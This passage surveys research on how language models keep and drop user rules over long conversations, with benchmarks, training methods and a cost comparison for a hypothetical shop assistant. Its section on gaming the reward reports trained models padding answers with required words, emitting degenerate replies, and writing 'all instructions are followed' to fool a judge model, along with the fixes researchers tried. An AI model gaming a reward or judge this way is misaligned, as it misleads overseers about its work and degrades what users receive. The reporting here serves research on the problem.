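Varshney and Yadav (2026), in *StateWise*, measure the two kinds of failure separately. Let $A_t$ be the set of rules in force at turn $t$ and $R_t$ the set that the user has withdrawn or replaced. A program computes $\text{check}(y_t, c)$, which is 1 if the reply $y_t$ satisfies rule $c$ and 0 otherwise. Then

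$$\text{persistence}_t = \frac{1}{|A_t|}\sum_{c \in A_t} \text{check}(y_t, c) \qquad \text{relapse}_t = \frac{1}{|R_t|}\sum_{c \in R_t} \text{check}(y_t, c)$$

If we count only Dana's own rules, the 55-word answer in plain sentences scores 0 percent on both persistence and relapse, while a 30-word answer in bullet points scores 100 percent on both.

A reply can also match a withdrawn rule by accident. If Dana had banned the word "very" and then lifted the ban, most replies still wouldn't contain it. Varshney and Yadav therefore count relapse only for kinds of rule that ordinary replies satisfy at most 10 percent of the time. They also ignore an old rule if the new one implies it, as when a limit of 40 words replaces a limit of 60. A conversation counts as successful only if every reply follows all the rules in force and none of the withdrawn ones.

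The relapse measure fits "no more bullet points" better than "you needn't use bullet points", after which a bulleted reply would be harmless.

### From three turns to fifty

An earlier benchmark, Multi-IF, extended IFEval to three turns by adding one rule at the second turn and another at the third. It has 4,501 conversations in eight languages. Kutomanov reports that the score of OpenAI's o1-preview fell from 87.7 percent at the first turn to 70.7 percent at the third. Because each later turn adds a rule, the drop doesn't show whether conversation length itself matters.

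Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, come closer to an answer with 1,400 simulated conversations of 50 turns each. They took their rules from real chats, such as a ban on pronouns, and tested 11 models. The table shows how far the share of replies that followed every rule in force fell between the first turn and the last:

| How the rules arrive | Average of 11 models | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite (the best) |
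|---|---|---|
| One rule at the start | 26% | Over 11% |
| Three rules at the start | 38% | 25% |
| One at the start, then two more | 63% | 40% |
| Rules added or replaced at random | 27% | 9% |

The first two rows keep the number of rules constant, so extra rules can't explain the fall there. The third row compares one rule at the start with three at the end, which exaggerates the effect of a long conversation. The judge's tendency to reject correct answers, described earlier, exaggerates it further. If its errors were independent, a model that never broke a rule would score about 88 percent with one rule and 69 percent with three. Even so, with three rules in force, models did worse when the rules had arrived one at a time than when they had arrived together.

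When a conversation outgrew a model's context window, the software cut off the oldest turns, possibly including the rules, which may explain some of the decline. It can't explain the last row, where every rule in force was at most 15 turns old.

Accuracy returned to its first-turn level when a rule was replaced, then fell faster than before. But Canaverde and colleagues scored only the rules in force, so a reply that also obeyed the replaced rule could still pass.

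*One Battle After Another* (Jia, Shen and colleagues, 2026) introduces EvolIF, a benchmark whose conversations look more like Dana's. Users add, change and remove rules, and leave topics and return to them. In one example, a user asks for a happy song about a school playground, with "kids" as its first word. The user later asks for a restaurant description aimed at older readers, then returns to the playground and asks for exactly 12 bullet points. The happy tone and the opening word apply again, but the rule about older readers no longer does.

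An EvolIF conversation ends when the model gets three replies in a row wrong. GPT-5, the best of the ten models tested, lasted 19.3 turns on average and followed every rule in 14.1 of them. Llama 4 Maverick lasted 8.1 turns and followed every rule in 3.9. Jia and colleagues also report a stability score, which is the share of replies in each conversation that follow every rule, averaged over conversations. GPT-5 scored 66.4 percent.

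After a faulty reply, GPT-5's next reply was flawless only 29 percent of the time, and no model reached 30 percent. The stopping rule accounts for part of this, because it makes every conversation end in failures. But the failures also cluster. About 73 percent of GPT-5's replies were flawless, and if its failures had been independent, its conversations would have averaged about 68 turns instead of 19. A likely reason is that a rule the model can't follow usually stays in force for the next turn. The simulated user never points out the mistake, so the model isn't prompted to correct it unless a critic does so.

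### Remembered but not followed

*When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (Zhu and Yuan, 2026) includes a conversation in which the user told GPT-5.4 at turn 9 never to recommend a product priced above $50. At turn 17, the model recommended headphones costing $349.

Zhu and Yuan tested seven models on 125 replies each, mostly within 12 turns. The share of replies that both answered the question and followed the earlier rule ranged from 62.4 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 100 percent for DeepSeek V4 Flash. For each failure, they copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy to list its instructions. The model could state the rule in 70 of 79 cases (88.6 percent), so helping models find the rule in the conversation would have fixed few of these failures.

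That percentage is less certain than it seems. Gemini produced 47 of the 79 failures, and in a smaller follow-up with ten conversations per model, it never restated its rule. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed its rule in six of those ten conversations but restated it in only one. In at least one case it refused to say what the rule was, so the question tests willingness as well as memory. The published scores are also inconsistent, since GPT-5.4 mini scores 98.4 percent overall but averages 89 percent across the five kinds of rule.

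A separate test of the other six models at turn 50 is more useful to a developer. The models could restate every numerical rule but followed only 79 percent of them, and all five failures involved counting something in the reply. A program that counts words would catch such mistakes without using the model.

### Tracking the rules and obeying them

Varshney and Yadav make a stronger case that knowing a rule and obeying it are different skills, because they do all their scoring with programs. They first tested an untrained Llama 3.1 8B on 240 scripted conversations of four to eight turns. Its persistence fell at every turn, from 88.7 percent at the first to 65.3 percent at the eighth. Relapse stayed between 9 and 13 percent with no trend. Later turns can have more rules in force, up to three, so conversation length may not be the only cause of the fall.

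An obvious remedy is to have the model write down the current rules before each reply. This made everything worse:

| | Ordinary chat | Model writes its own list first |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 79.3% | 58.7% |
| Relapse | 10.9% | 16.2% |
| Successful conversations | 27.5% | 8.8% |

The model's list was exactly right only 0.3 percent of the time. It left out rules, confused one kind with another and invented rules from the content of the task. Its list of withdrawn rules was always empty. A stronger model would probably keep a better list, but a support chat that runs on a small model could make the same mistakes.

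Varshney and Yadav then trained the model in three stages:

1. The model learned to follow single rules, to summarise a conversation as a list of active and withdrawn rules, and to reply when given the correct list.
2. It wrote lists and replies for new conversations. A program kept only the turns in which the list was exactly right and the reply followed every active rule and no withdrawn one. The model then trained on those turns.
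3. It trained on pairs of replies to the same conversation. In most pairs, the worse reply applied a withdrawn rule and the better one passed every check.

The third stage used direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the better reply in each pair relative to the worse one. It needed only 931 pairs of replies and 17 minutes on two graphics processors.

The table shows results on 300 test conversations with 18 kinds of rule, six of them absent from training. In the last row, the untrained model received a correct list of the active rules at every turn.

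| Model | Persistence | Relapse | Successful conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 79.9% | 13.0% | 29.0% |
| After stage 2 | 85.3% | 24.6% | 32.7% |
| After stage 3 (StateWise) | 83.4% | 9.4% | 37.0% |
| Untrained, with a correct list | 87.7% | 14.8% | 39.0% |

After the second stage, the model could track the rules by listing them, but it didn't reliably follow its list. On familiar kinds of rule, the list was exactly right in 92 percent of turns, yet relapse had risen from 11.0 to 25.8 percent. (On the test set with unfamiliar kinds, the list was right only about half the time.) The training seems to have made the model better at applying any rule it had seen, including withdrawn ones. Even training on single prompts rather than conversations raised relapse from 13.0 to 16.4 percent.

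The stage-two filter discards replies that relapse, so the model learns that they are bad only in the third stage. When Varshney and Yadav used only pairs in which the worse reply broke an active rule, relapse rose further, to 28.4 percent. Swapping the labels on half the pairs removed the benefit, so the benefit came specifically from the contrast between applying and dropping a withdrawn rule.

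Their headline result is that the third stage cut relapse by 8 to 22 points across two models, but that drop is measured from the second stage, which had roughly doubled relapse in Llama. Compared with the untrained Llama, relapse fell by 3.6 points in the table above. In a repeat with a new training run, it fell by 2.6 points, which could be chance. Relapse fell more in Qwen2.5 7B, from 23.0 to 14.4 percent.

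The training also made Llama worse at ordinary instruction following. Its all-rules accuracy fell from 72.5 to 66.0 percent on IFEval and from 40.0 to 33.6 percent at Multi-IF's third turn. Averaging the trained and untrained models' weights recovered most of this loss and raised the share of successful conversations to 41.3 percent, but the relapse rate rose again, to 15.2 percent. All these rules are about form, such as capitals or bullet points, so the results may not extend to a rule like the shop's ban on promising delivery dates.

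### Restating the rules at every turn

A team that can't train its model can restate the rules instead. *MMMT-IF* (Epstein, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 71 conversations of up to 20 turns, with up to six rules in each, and found the average gain of 22.3 points mentioned earlier. Per-rule accuracy rose from 77.1 to 97.4 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 47.3 to 73.9 percent for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

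Epstein and colleagues conclude that models struggle to find the earlier rules. The models Zhu and Yuan tested could often reproduce a rule they had just broken, which suggests that restating a rule also helps by giving it more influence over the reply, even when the model can already retrieve it. In Zhu and Yuan's version of the remedy, software restates the rule at each turn in a form that a program can check, then checks the reply and allows up to two retries. At turn 12 this raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 54.0 to 78.4 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 88 to 96 percent. Restating the rule accounted for 62 percent of the recovered compliance, and checking with retries for about a quarter.

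No rule in MMMT-IF ever lapses, so restating them all is always correct. Zhu and Yuan tested what happens when the list is out of date. After the user had changed or withdrawn a rule, seven models answered five conversations each under three conditions:

| What the model received | Replies that followed the old rule |
|---|---|
| The conversation alone | 1 of 35 |
| The conversation and an outdated list | 26 of 35 |
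| The conversation and an updated list | 0 of 35 |

An outdated list was far worse than no list. These models tracked the change correctly from the conversation, but the software's list then made them follow the old rule. If the shop's program restated "use bullet points" at Dana's fourth message, it would cause the mistake it was meant to prevent.

### Should the prompt mention withdrawn rules?

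Varshney and Yadav found that the untrained Llama relapsed more often when withdrawn rules were listed under a heading such as "do not follow". Relapse was 14.8 percent when the model received a correct list of only the active rules at every turn, and 38.0 percent when the list also named the withdrawn rules. They suggest that any prominent mention of an old rule, even a negated one, makes a small model more likely to apply it.

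Zhu (2026), in *Dead text or binding clause?*, found that a brief mention can help. In the tests, a user asks for a program with several extra functions and then cancels one. Qwen3 8B included the cancelled function 1.1 percent of the time with two such requests and 40.3 percent of the time with eight. In one case, it wrote the function beside a comment marking it as removed. Two stronger models never included the cancelled function in about 600 attempts each, so the problem may be mostly confined to small models.

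In a further test, Zhu added one sentence to the conversation:

| Added sentence | Relapse |
|---|---|
| None | 13.5% |
| An irrelevant note of similar length | 14.0% |
| A note that the user had cancelled the rule | 8.7% |
| A note of what to do instead | 4.7% |

The two studies differ in their models, tasks and form of reminder. A single sentence about one cancelled rule may clarify the situation, while a list repeated at every turn keeps reintroducing the old rules. Nobody has compared the two forms in the same test. For Dana, the safest wording is probably "write in plain sentences", which tells the assistant what to do without mentioning bullet points.

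Zhu's full system, ReBIND, keeps an external record in which each rule has its own checker and cancelled rules are marked but kept. Before the model writes, the software turns the rules still in force into a new prompt that replaces the conversation. Relapse fell to zero in 378 usable answers, but the new prompt omits the name of the cancelled function, so the model could hardly include it. Varshney and Yadav's list was added to the conversation, with the old requests still there, and relapse was no lower than without the list. Removing the old request may therefore matter more than listing the current ones.

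The shop can't discard the whole conversation because it also contains Dana's order number and complaint. It could try deleting the withdrawn request from the copy that the model reads. With ReBIND, formatting errors made 6.0 percent of answers unusable, compared with 0.2 percent without it. ReBIND also used about one and a half times as many tokens.

### Giving the critic the right list

Zhu also tested the record inside a loop in which programs checked the model's answers. If an answer failed a check, the model received a report of the faults and tried again, up to three attempts in all. Final answers relapsed 25.0 percent of the time when the checker had no record of cancellations, and 2.5 percent of the time when it did. The model and the budget were the same, so the difference came from giving the checker the record of which rules had lapsed. Writing the prompt from the record beforehand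 removed the remaining relapses.

The record in that experiment was correct because the researchers wrote the conversations. In a real chat, a system has to infer the rules from what the customer says. In *GraphIF*, Li, Lin and colleagues have a model do this by building a graph of the conversation. Each turn is a node, and labelled links connect the current message to relevant earlier turns. One label marks a rule that applies to all later replies, and others mark a message that modifies or summarises earlier content. The model adds one kind of link at a time until it finds no more. Software then converts the graph into a written explanation, which the model uses to rewrite its first draft.

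In conversations of more than 20 turns, this single rewrite raised Llama 3.1 8B's all-rules accuracy from 27.5 to 80.4 percent. The larger Qwen2.5 14B gained less, from 75.7 to 82.2 percent. GPT-4o did the scoring, with some human verification. The rewrite was not compared with an ordinary self-refinement loop.

The method worked much better when the model found the links step by step. When Qwen2.5 7B found them all in one pass on one dataset, its rewritten replies followed every rule 21.7 percent of the time, compared with 51.3 percent for its unrevised drafts. In the three other combinations of model and dataset, the one-pass version still improved on the drafts, but by much less than the full method did.

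GraphIF has no label for a withdrawn rule. If it recorded Dana's bullet points as a rule for all later replies, nothing in the graph would clearly cancel them. The remedies therefore cover different parts of the problem:

| Remedy | Who keeps the list | Tested with withdrawn rules? | Tested with checking or rewriting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restating every rule (MMMT-IF) | The researchers' script | No | No |
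| Restating, checking and retrying (Zhu and Yuan) | The researchers' script | Yes, but the test concerned the list, not the retries | Yes |
| StateWise | The trained model | Yes | No |
| ReBIND | Software, from scripted changes | Yes | Yes, for code |
| GraphIF | A model reading the conversation | No | Yes, one rewrite |

None of these studies tests the full process the shop needs, in which a model notices when ordinary customer messages add or withdraw rules and passes the updated list to a critic and refiner. A critic and refiner could use StateWise's list, but so far the model that produces the list has only used it to write its own reply.

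A reasonable design for the shop would use a separate model call to read each new message and propose a change to the record of rules, such as "withdraw bullet points", which ordinary code would then apply. The drafting prompt and the refiner would receive only the rules in force, worded positively. The checker would also receive the withdrawn rules, so that it could flag a reply that used bullet points again. Each entry should include who set the rule, because Dana may cancel her own word limit but not the shop's ban on delivery dates. It should also include the topic, because a format she wanted for comparing kettles may not apply to a question about opening hours.

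The call that proposes the change is the weak point, because a mistake there affects every later reply. If it handles each change correctly 95 percent of the time and nothing corrects its errors, the record has only a 77 percent chance of being right after five changes. The assistant could ask Dana to confirm an unclear change, but that would use up the one question it may ask in that reply.

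## Training models to need fewer revisions

A self-refinement loop runs for every reply, so the shop pays for a call to the critic, and Dana waits for it, even when the first draft is good. The alternative is to pay for the revisions once, during training, so that the model's first drafts are closer to what the loop would return.

### Training on revised answers

This idea is older than Self-Refine. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wanted to make an assistant harmless without paying people to label harmful answers. They wrote 16 principles and used them as follows:

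1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt that someone wrote to provoke harm. Asked how to hack into a neighbour's wifi, it recommends an app.
2. The program draws one principle at random and asks the model to criticise its answer. The model replies that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal.
3. The model rewrites the answer to remove the fault. The new version advises against hacking.
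4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat with newly drawn principles, for four revisions in all.
5. A model that has had no such training yet learns from the prompts and all the revised answers, without the critiques. It also learns from ordinary helpful answers, so that it stays useful.

After step 5, the model answers in a single call, with no principles or critique in its prompt. Each of the 182,831 prompts needed one draft and four pairs of critique and revision, so the loop took about 1.65 million calls, but no user had to wait for them.

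Human raters found the trained model less harmful but also less helpful than the helpful-only one. A second stage, which trained the assistant on a model's preferences between pairs of answers, reduced harm much further.

The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were still generally less harmful than the drafts. For large models, asking for a revision without a critique worked about as well. An occasional bad critique probably matters less here than in a system that revises live replies, because it spoils one training example rather than a reply to a customer. A mistake the critic makes consistently would be worse, since the model would learn it.

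Constitutional AI doesn't show that training helps a model follow many rules at once. Each revision applied one principle, and the raters judged how harmful an answer was, not how many principles it followed. The method also builds the principles into the model, so a shop that used it would have to retrain its assistant after changing the word limit.

### When no answer keeps every rule

Newer methods train a model to follow whatever rules its prompt contains. Many use pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better than the other, as StateWise did for withdrawn rules. Revision can supply the better answer, and Park's Re5 also provides training data. However, a flawless answer is hard to get when there are many rules.

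Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following*, measured how hard. They took five replies from Llama 3.1 8B to each of 5,000 messages and checked how often the better reply in a pair kept every rule:

| Source of the better reply | Fewer than five rules | Five or more rules |
|---|---|---|
| The sampled replies | 59% | 23% |
| The best sample, refined by GPT-4o mini | 81% | 28% |

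Refinement helped a lot with short lists and hardly at all with long ones.

Training a model to prefer one reply over another can teach it to break rules if the preferred reply breaks rules that the other follows. Suppose one reply follows rules A, B, C and D, and another follows D, E and F. The first is preferred because it follows more rules, but training on this pair also teaches the model to break E and F.

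Reverse Preference Optimization solves this by changing the prompt instead of the reply. It reverses the rules the first reply broke, so "fewer than 200 words" becomes "at least 200 words". The first reply now follows all six rules, and the second follows only D. The method also makes another pair from the same two replies by changing the prompt to suit the second reply.

Let $x'$ be the changed prompt, $y_w$ the reply that now keeps every rule, $y_l$ the other reply, and $g$ the number of rules on which they differ, here five. Training minimises

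$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x')}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x')} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x')}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x')} - \gamma g\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the model before this training, $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are constants. The two fractions measure how much training has raised the probability of each reply. The last term requires a wider gap between replies that differ on more rules. Without it, the formula is ordinary direct preference optimisation, the method StateWise used.

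Self-refinement is still used to prepare the data. GPT-4o mini wrote practice conversations of up to five turns. When a reply followed fewer than 80 percent of its rules, the model refined it up to three times, and if the reply still fell short, the software ended the conversation. This kept bad replies out of the conversation history. The pairs themselves came from the reversed rules.

On SysBench, a test of standing rules over five-turn conversations, Llama 3.1 8B kept every rule in 55.9 percent of replies before training, 66.7 percent after training on ordinary pairs and 71.3 percent after training on reversed ones. The improvement was much smaller on Multi-IF, which is less like the training data. The scores at the third turn were 58.0, 58.5 and 60.6 percent, in the same order.

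Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some rules can't be reversed. Others can, but a developer may not want the opposite rule. For example, reversing the shop's ban on promising delivery dates would create training prompts that tell the assistant to promise them.

### Rewarding the rules a model keeps

Reinforcement learning can train a model without a flawless example. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a program or judge scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. This works only if the model sometimes writes a good answer. *VerIF* (2025) found that it often does. When two models had 64 attempts at each IFEval prompt instead of one, their success rates rose by over 20 percent.

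In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) added several rules to each of about 60,000 to 100,000 training requests. They used programs to score the answers and rewarded the model for each rule it kept. To test whether the skill carried over to new rules, they built IFBench, which has 58 kinds of rule that the training never used, such as writing two statements for every question. Training raised the scores of Tülu 3 8B, a small open model, from 81.1 to 92.2 percent on IFEval and from 25.5 to 44.6 percent on IFBench.

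Training on prompts with up to five or six rules gave better results than training on prompts with up to three, even though neither IFEval nor IFBench tests more than three rules in a prompt. In a separate comparison on identical prompts, reinforcement learning beat training on preference pairs by 10 points on IFEval but only 1.3 points on IFBench, so its advantage was mostly on familiar kinds of rules.

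Ye, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MulDimIF*, also rewarded models for the number of rules they followed. On their test, the average accuracy of 18 models fell from 80.8 percent with one category of rule to 36.8 percent with four categories and up to eight rules. They then trained six models on 7,906 prompts. The models improved on this test, on IFEval and at Multi-IF's third turn, although every training prompt had only one turn. Training changed the models' parameters most in the parts that handle attention. That fits the idea that models miss rules because they attend to them too little, but Ye and colleagues didn't test whether changing only those parts would be enough.

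Programs can't score a rule such as "acknowledge the complaint". In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) handled such rules with a rubric, a list of yes-or-no questions that a judge model answers about each reply. They first trained Llama 4 Maverick as the judge, using experts' verdicts. Its agreement with people rose from 0.515 to 0.728, where 1 is perfect, and matched that of o3-mini.

They then trained another copy of Llama 4 Maverick to write the replies. The reward was 1 if the judge answered yes to every question and 0 otherwise. All-rules accuracy on their benchmark rose from 51.4 to 58.1 percent. A different model, o3-mini, scored the benchmark, so the gain didn't come only from learning to satisfy the judge used in training.

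Rewarding the share of rules kept raised accuracy to only 53.6 percent, which suggests that a model learns to keep every rule best when it is rewarded only for keeping all of them. But rewarding the share worked better for rules carried over from earlier turns, which matter most in a long support chat. It scored 64.4 percent on those rules, against 56.4 percent for the all-or-nothing reward. A mixture of the two rewards has a published average of 55.7 percent, but its three category scores average 52.8 percent. If a list is so long that every attempt fails, an all-or-nothing reward would teach the model nothing, because every attempt would score 0.

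### How models game the reward

Training on a reward teaches a model whatever raises the reward, which may not be what the developer wanted. A model trained by Pyatkin and colleagues had to work out the best price for a flower shop's pots and include words such as "call" and "shoulder" in its answer. It kept repeating the required words in bold and never addressed the pricing problem.

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, found that this is a general problem. They trained small models in five configurations, using programs to assign the rewards. On average, all-rules accuracy on IFBench rose from 27.0 to 44.9 percent, while GPT-5.6 Sol's rating of answer quality fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10. Leading models show similar behaviour. When a request included a rule to use exactly five numbers, DeepSeek V4 Pro's whole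 answer was "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". This answer followed the rule but scored 2 out of 10 for quality, while the model's answer to the same request without the rule scored 9.3.

Even the examples that Ye and colleagues give of their success have this fault. One model, asked for the colour of an apple in at most five words, including "red", wrote "The Red Color." after training. Another learned to capitalise every word in a guide to pronouncing "Gaza", but changed the first sound from a g to a z. Ye and colleagues found no loss on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. The questions in those tests have no added rules, so the tests wouldn't detect answers that get worse only when there are rules to follow.

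Models can also game a judge. Early in training, He and colleagues' model began adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its replies, which misled the judge into passing them. The researchers added two questions to every rubric: whether the reply was free of such self-praise and whether it was complete. They report that this stopped the behaviour, but give examples rather than a count.

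If a rubric leaves something out, training on it can make answers worse overall, even with a judge that can't be fooled. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a trained model beat its untrained version when strong judges used the rubric, but lost when similar judges compared the answers as a whole. The rubric rewarded covering every point more than it penalised wordiness, wrong facts and irrelevance.

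One remedy is to reward general quality as well. Among answers that followed at least one rule, Pyatkin and colleagues gave a bonus to those that scored well with a model trained on people's preferences and a penalty to those that scored badly. This restored most of the quality lost on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness. The score had fallen from 33.5 to 21.3, and with the added reward it was 31.6. But the IFBench score was only 30.0 percent instead of 44.6, so about three-quarters of the improvement in following new rules was lost.

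Yoon and colleagues found a better compromise that needs no judge. Their method, CALIF, uses the original model to measure how likely an answer would be if the user had made the request without any rules. Let $\ell$ be the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, measured this way. The program also calculates it for two answers that the original model wrote before training: $\ell_0$ for its answer to the request with the rules, and $\ell_1$ for its answer without them. If $v$ is the share of rules kept, the reward is

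$$r = \begin{cases} v & \text{if } \ell < \ell_0 \\ v + 0.1 & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1 \text{ and } v > 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } \ell > \ell_1 \end{cases}$$

A string of five numbers is a very unlikely answer to an ordinary question, so it should get no bonus. The upper limit is needed because repetitive text is very predictable. When Yoon and colleagues simply rewarded likelihood, one model's answers grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens and their quality fell by half. With both limits, all-rules accuracy averaged 34.6 percent and quality averaged 4.6. The method kept about 43 percent of the gain in rule following without making the answers worse.

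If the shop trained its assistant on its eight rules alone, the model could learn to send everyone "I'm sorry to hear that. What is your order number?" That reply breaks almost none of the rules, even when the customer only wants to know the opening hours. The reward would also have to depend on whether the reply answers the message.

### Revising before answering

A reasoning model can check and revise its plan before it answers, which moves part of the loop inside a single call. He and colleagues and Ye and colleagues both compared models with more and less reasoning:

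| Model | Test | Little or no reasoning | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | AdvancedIF | 75.5% | 77.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | AdvancedIF | 74.5% | 74.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | AdvancedIF | 60.9% | 68.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | AdvancedIF | 58.2% | 63.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | MulDimIF, one category of rule | 85.0% | 86.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | MulDimIF, four categories | 34.0% | 46.0% |

Reasoning helped most where the model had been doing badly. It barely helped Gemini 3 Pro, perhaps because training had already improved its first attempts, or because its lowest setting still allows some reasoning.

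Even with reasoning, models still fall short on harder tests. In 2026, Surge AI, a company that sells training data, released ComplexConstraints, a set of 75 workplace tasks on which the top models score under 40 percent. The tasks have an average of 21 requirements each, and many are conditional. For example, a refund may be automatic below a certain balance unless the customer's fraud score is too high.

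Surge also trained Qwen3 4B on 1,000 similar tasks, which raised the share of requirements it met from 57.9 to 73.4 percent, about level with a Qwen model 60 times its size. Although the training tasks had a single turn, the model's score on a separate test of retaining instructions over a conversation also rose, from 23.6 to 45.7 percent. It would still need plenty of revision, because at 73.4 percent per requirement, only about one answer in 500 would meet 20 independent requirements.

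An outside check can still help a reasoning model a lot. Kariyappa and Suh had Gemma 4 31B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3 review their own drafts against the system prompt and rewrite any that broke it. This cut failures on format rules by 81 to 99 percent. The review can catch replies that ignore a correct decision made in the reasoning, a problem that better reasoning would not necessarily fix.

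The review added 48 percent to the median response time on messages that needed no rewrite. A faster version checks the user's message while the model is drafting, and restarts the draft with a warning if it finds a conflict. This version added only 17 percent, but it can't catch a fault that first appears in the reply.

These results come from cases where users asked for something the system prompt forbids, so they don't show how much a review would help with 20 compatible rules. A fixed reminder about which instructions take priority also reduced the failures sharply, without any review. None of these studies ran a self-refinement loop on a model both before and after training it to follow rules, so it isn't clear how much the loop still helps once the first drafts improve.

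### Paying once or paying for every reply

Let $T$ be the cost of training, $c$ the cost of one call and $k$ the average number of calls the loop makes per reply. If the trained model needs only one call, training becomes cheaper after

$$N = \frac{T}{(k-1)c}$$

replies. Pyatkin and colleagues' training took eight graphics processors about a day, or 192 processor-hours. At an assumed price of 3 dollars an hour, that is 576 dollars. The table assumes that a call costs 0.2 cents. The last column adds 10,000 dollars for preparing data, testing and failed attempts, which is probably more realistic.

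| How the loop runs | Calls per reply | Break-even, training run only | Break-even with 10,000 dollars of other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft, critique and revise every reply | 3 | 144,000 replies | 2.6 million |
| Check every revision as well | 4 | 96,000 replies | 1.8 million |
| Revise and recheck only the 20% of drafts that fail | 2.4 | 206,000 replies | 3.8 million |

A shop that sends 500 replies a day would take almost ten years to reach 1.8 million, and it would have replaced the model many times by then. A company that sends a million a day would reach that total in two days. Training therefore makes the most sense for the companies that develop models, whose customers then get the benefit without paying for it separately.

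The calculation assumes that both routes give equally good replies, which the evidence doesn't establish. It also leaves out speed, and the trained model is faster because it needs only one call per reply. But the owner can correct a faulty critic's prompt in minutes, while correcting a fault the model has learned means training it again.

The shop can start with the loop and train a model later. If support staff check the revisions and save the good ones with the messages that prompted them, the shop will have its own training examples by the time it has enough customers to justify the cost of training.
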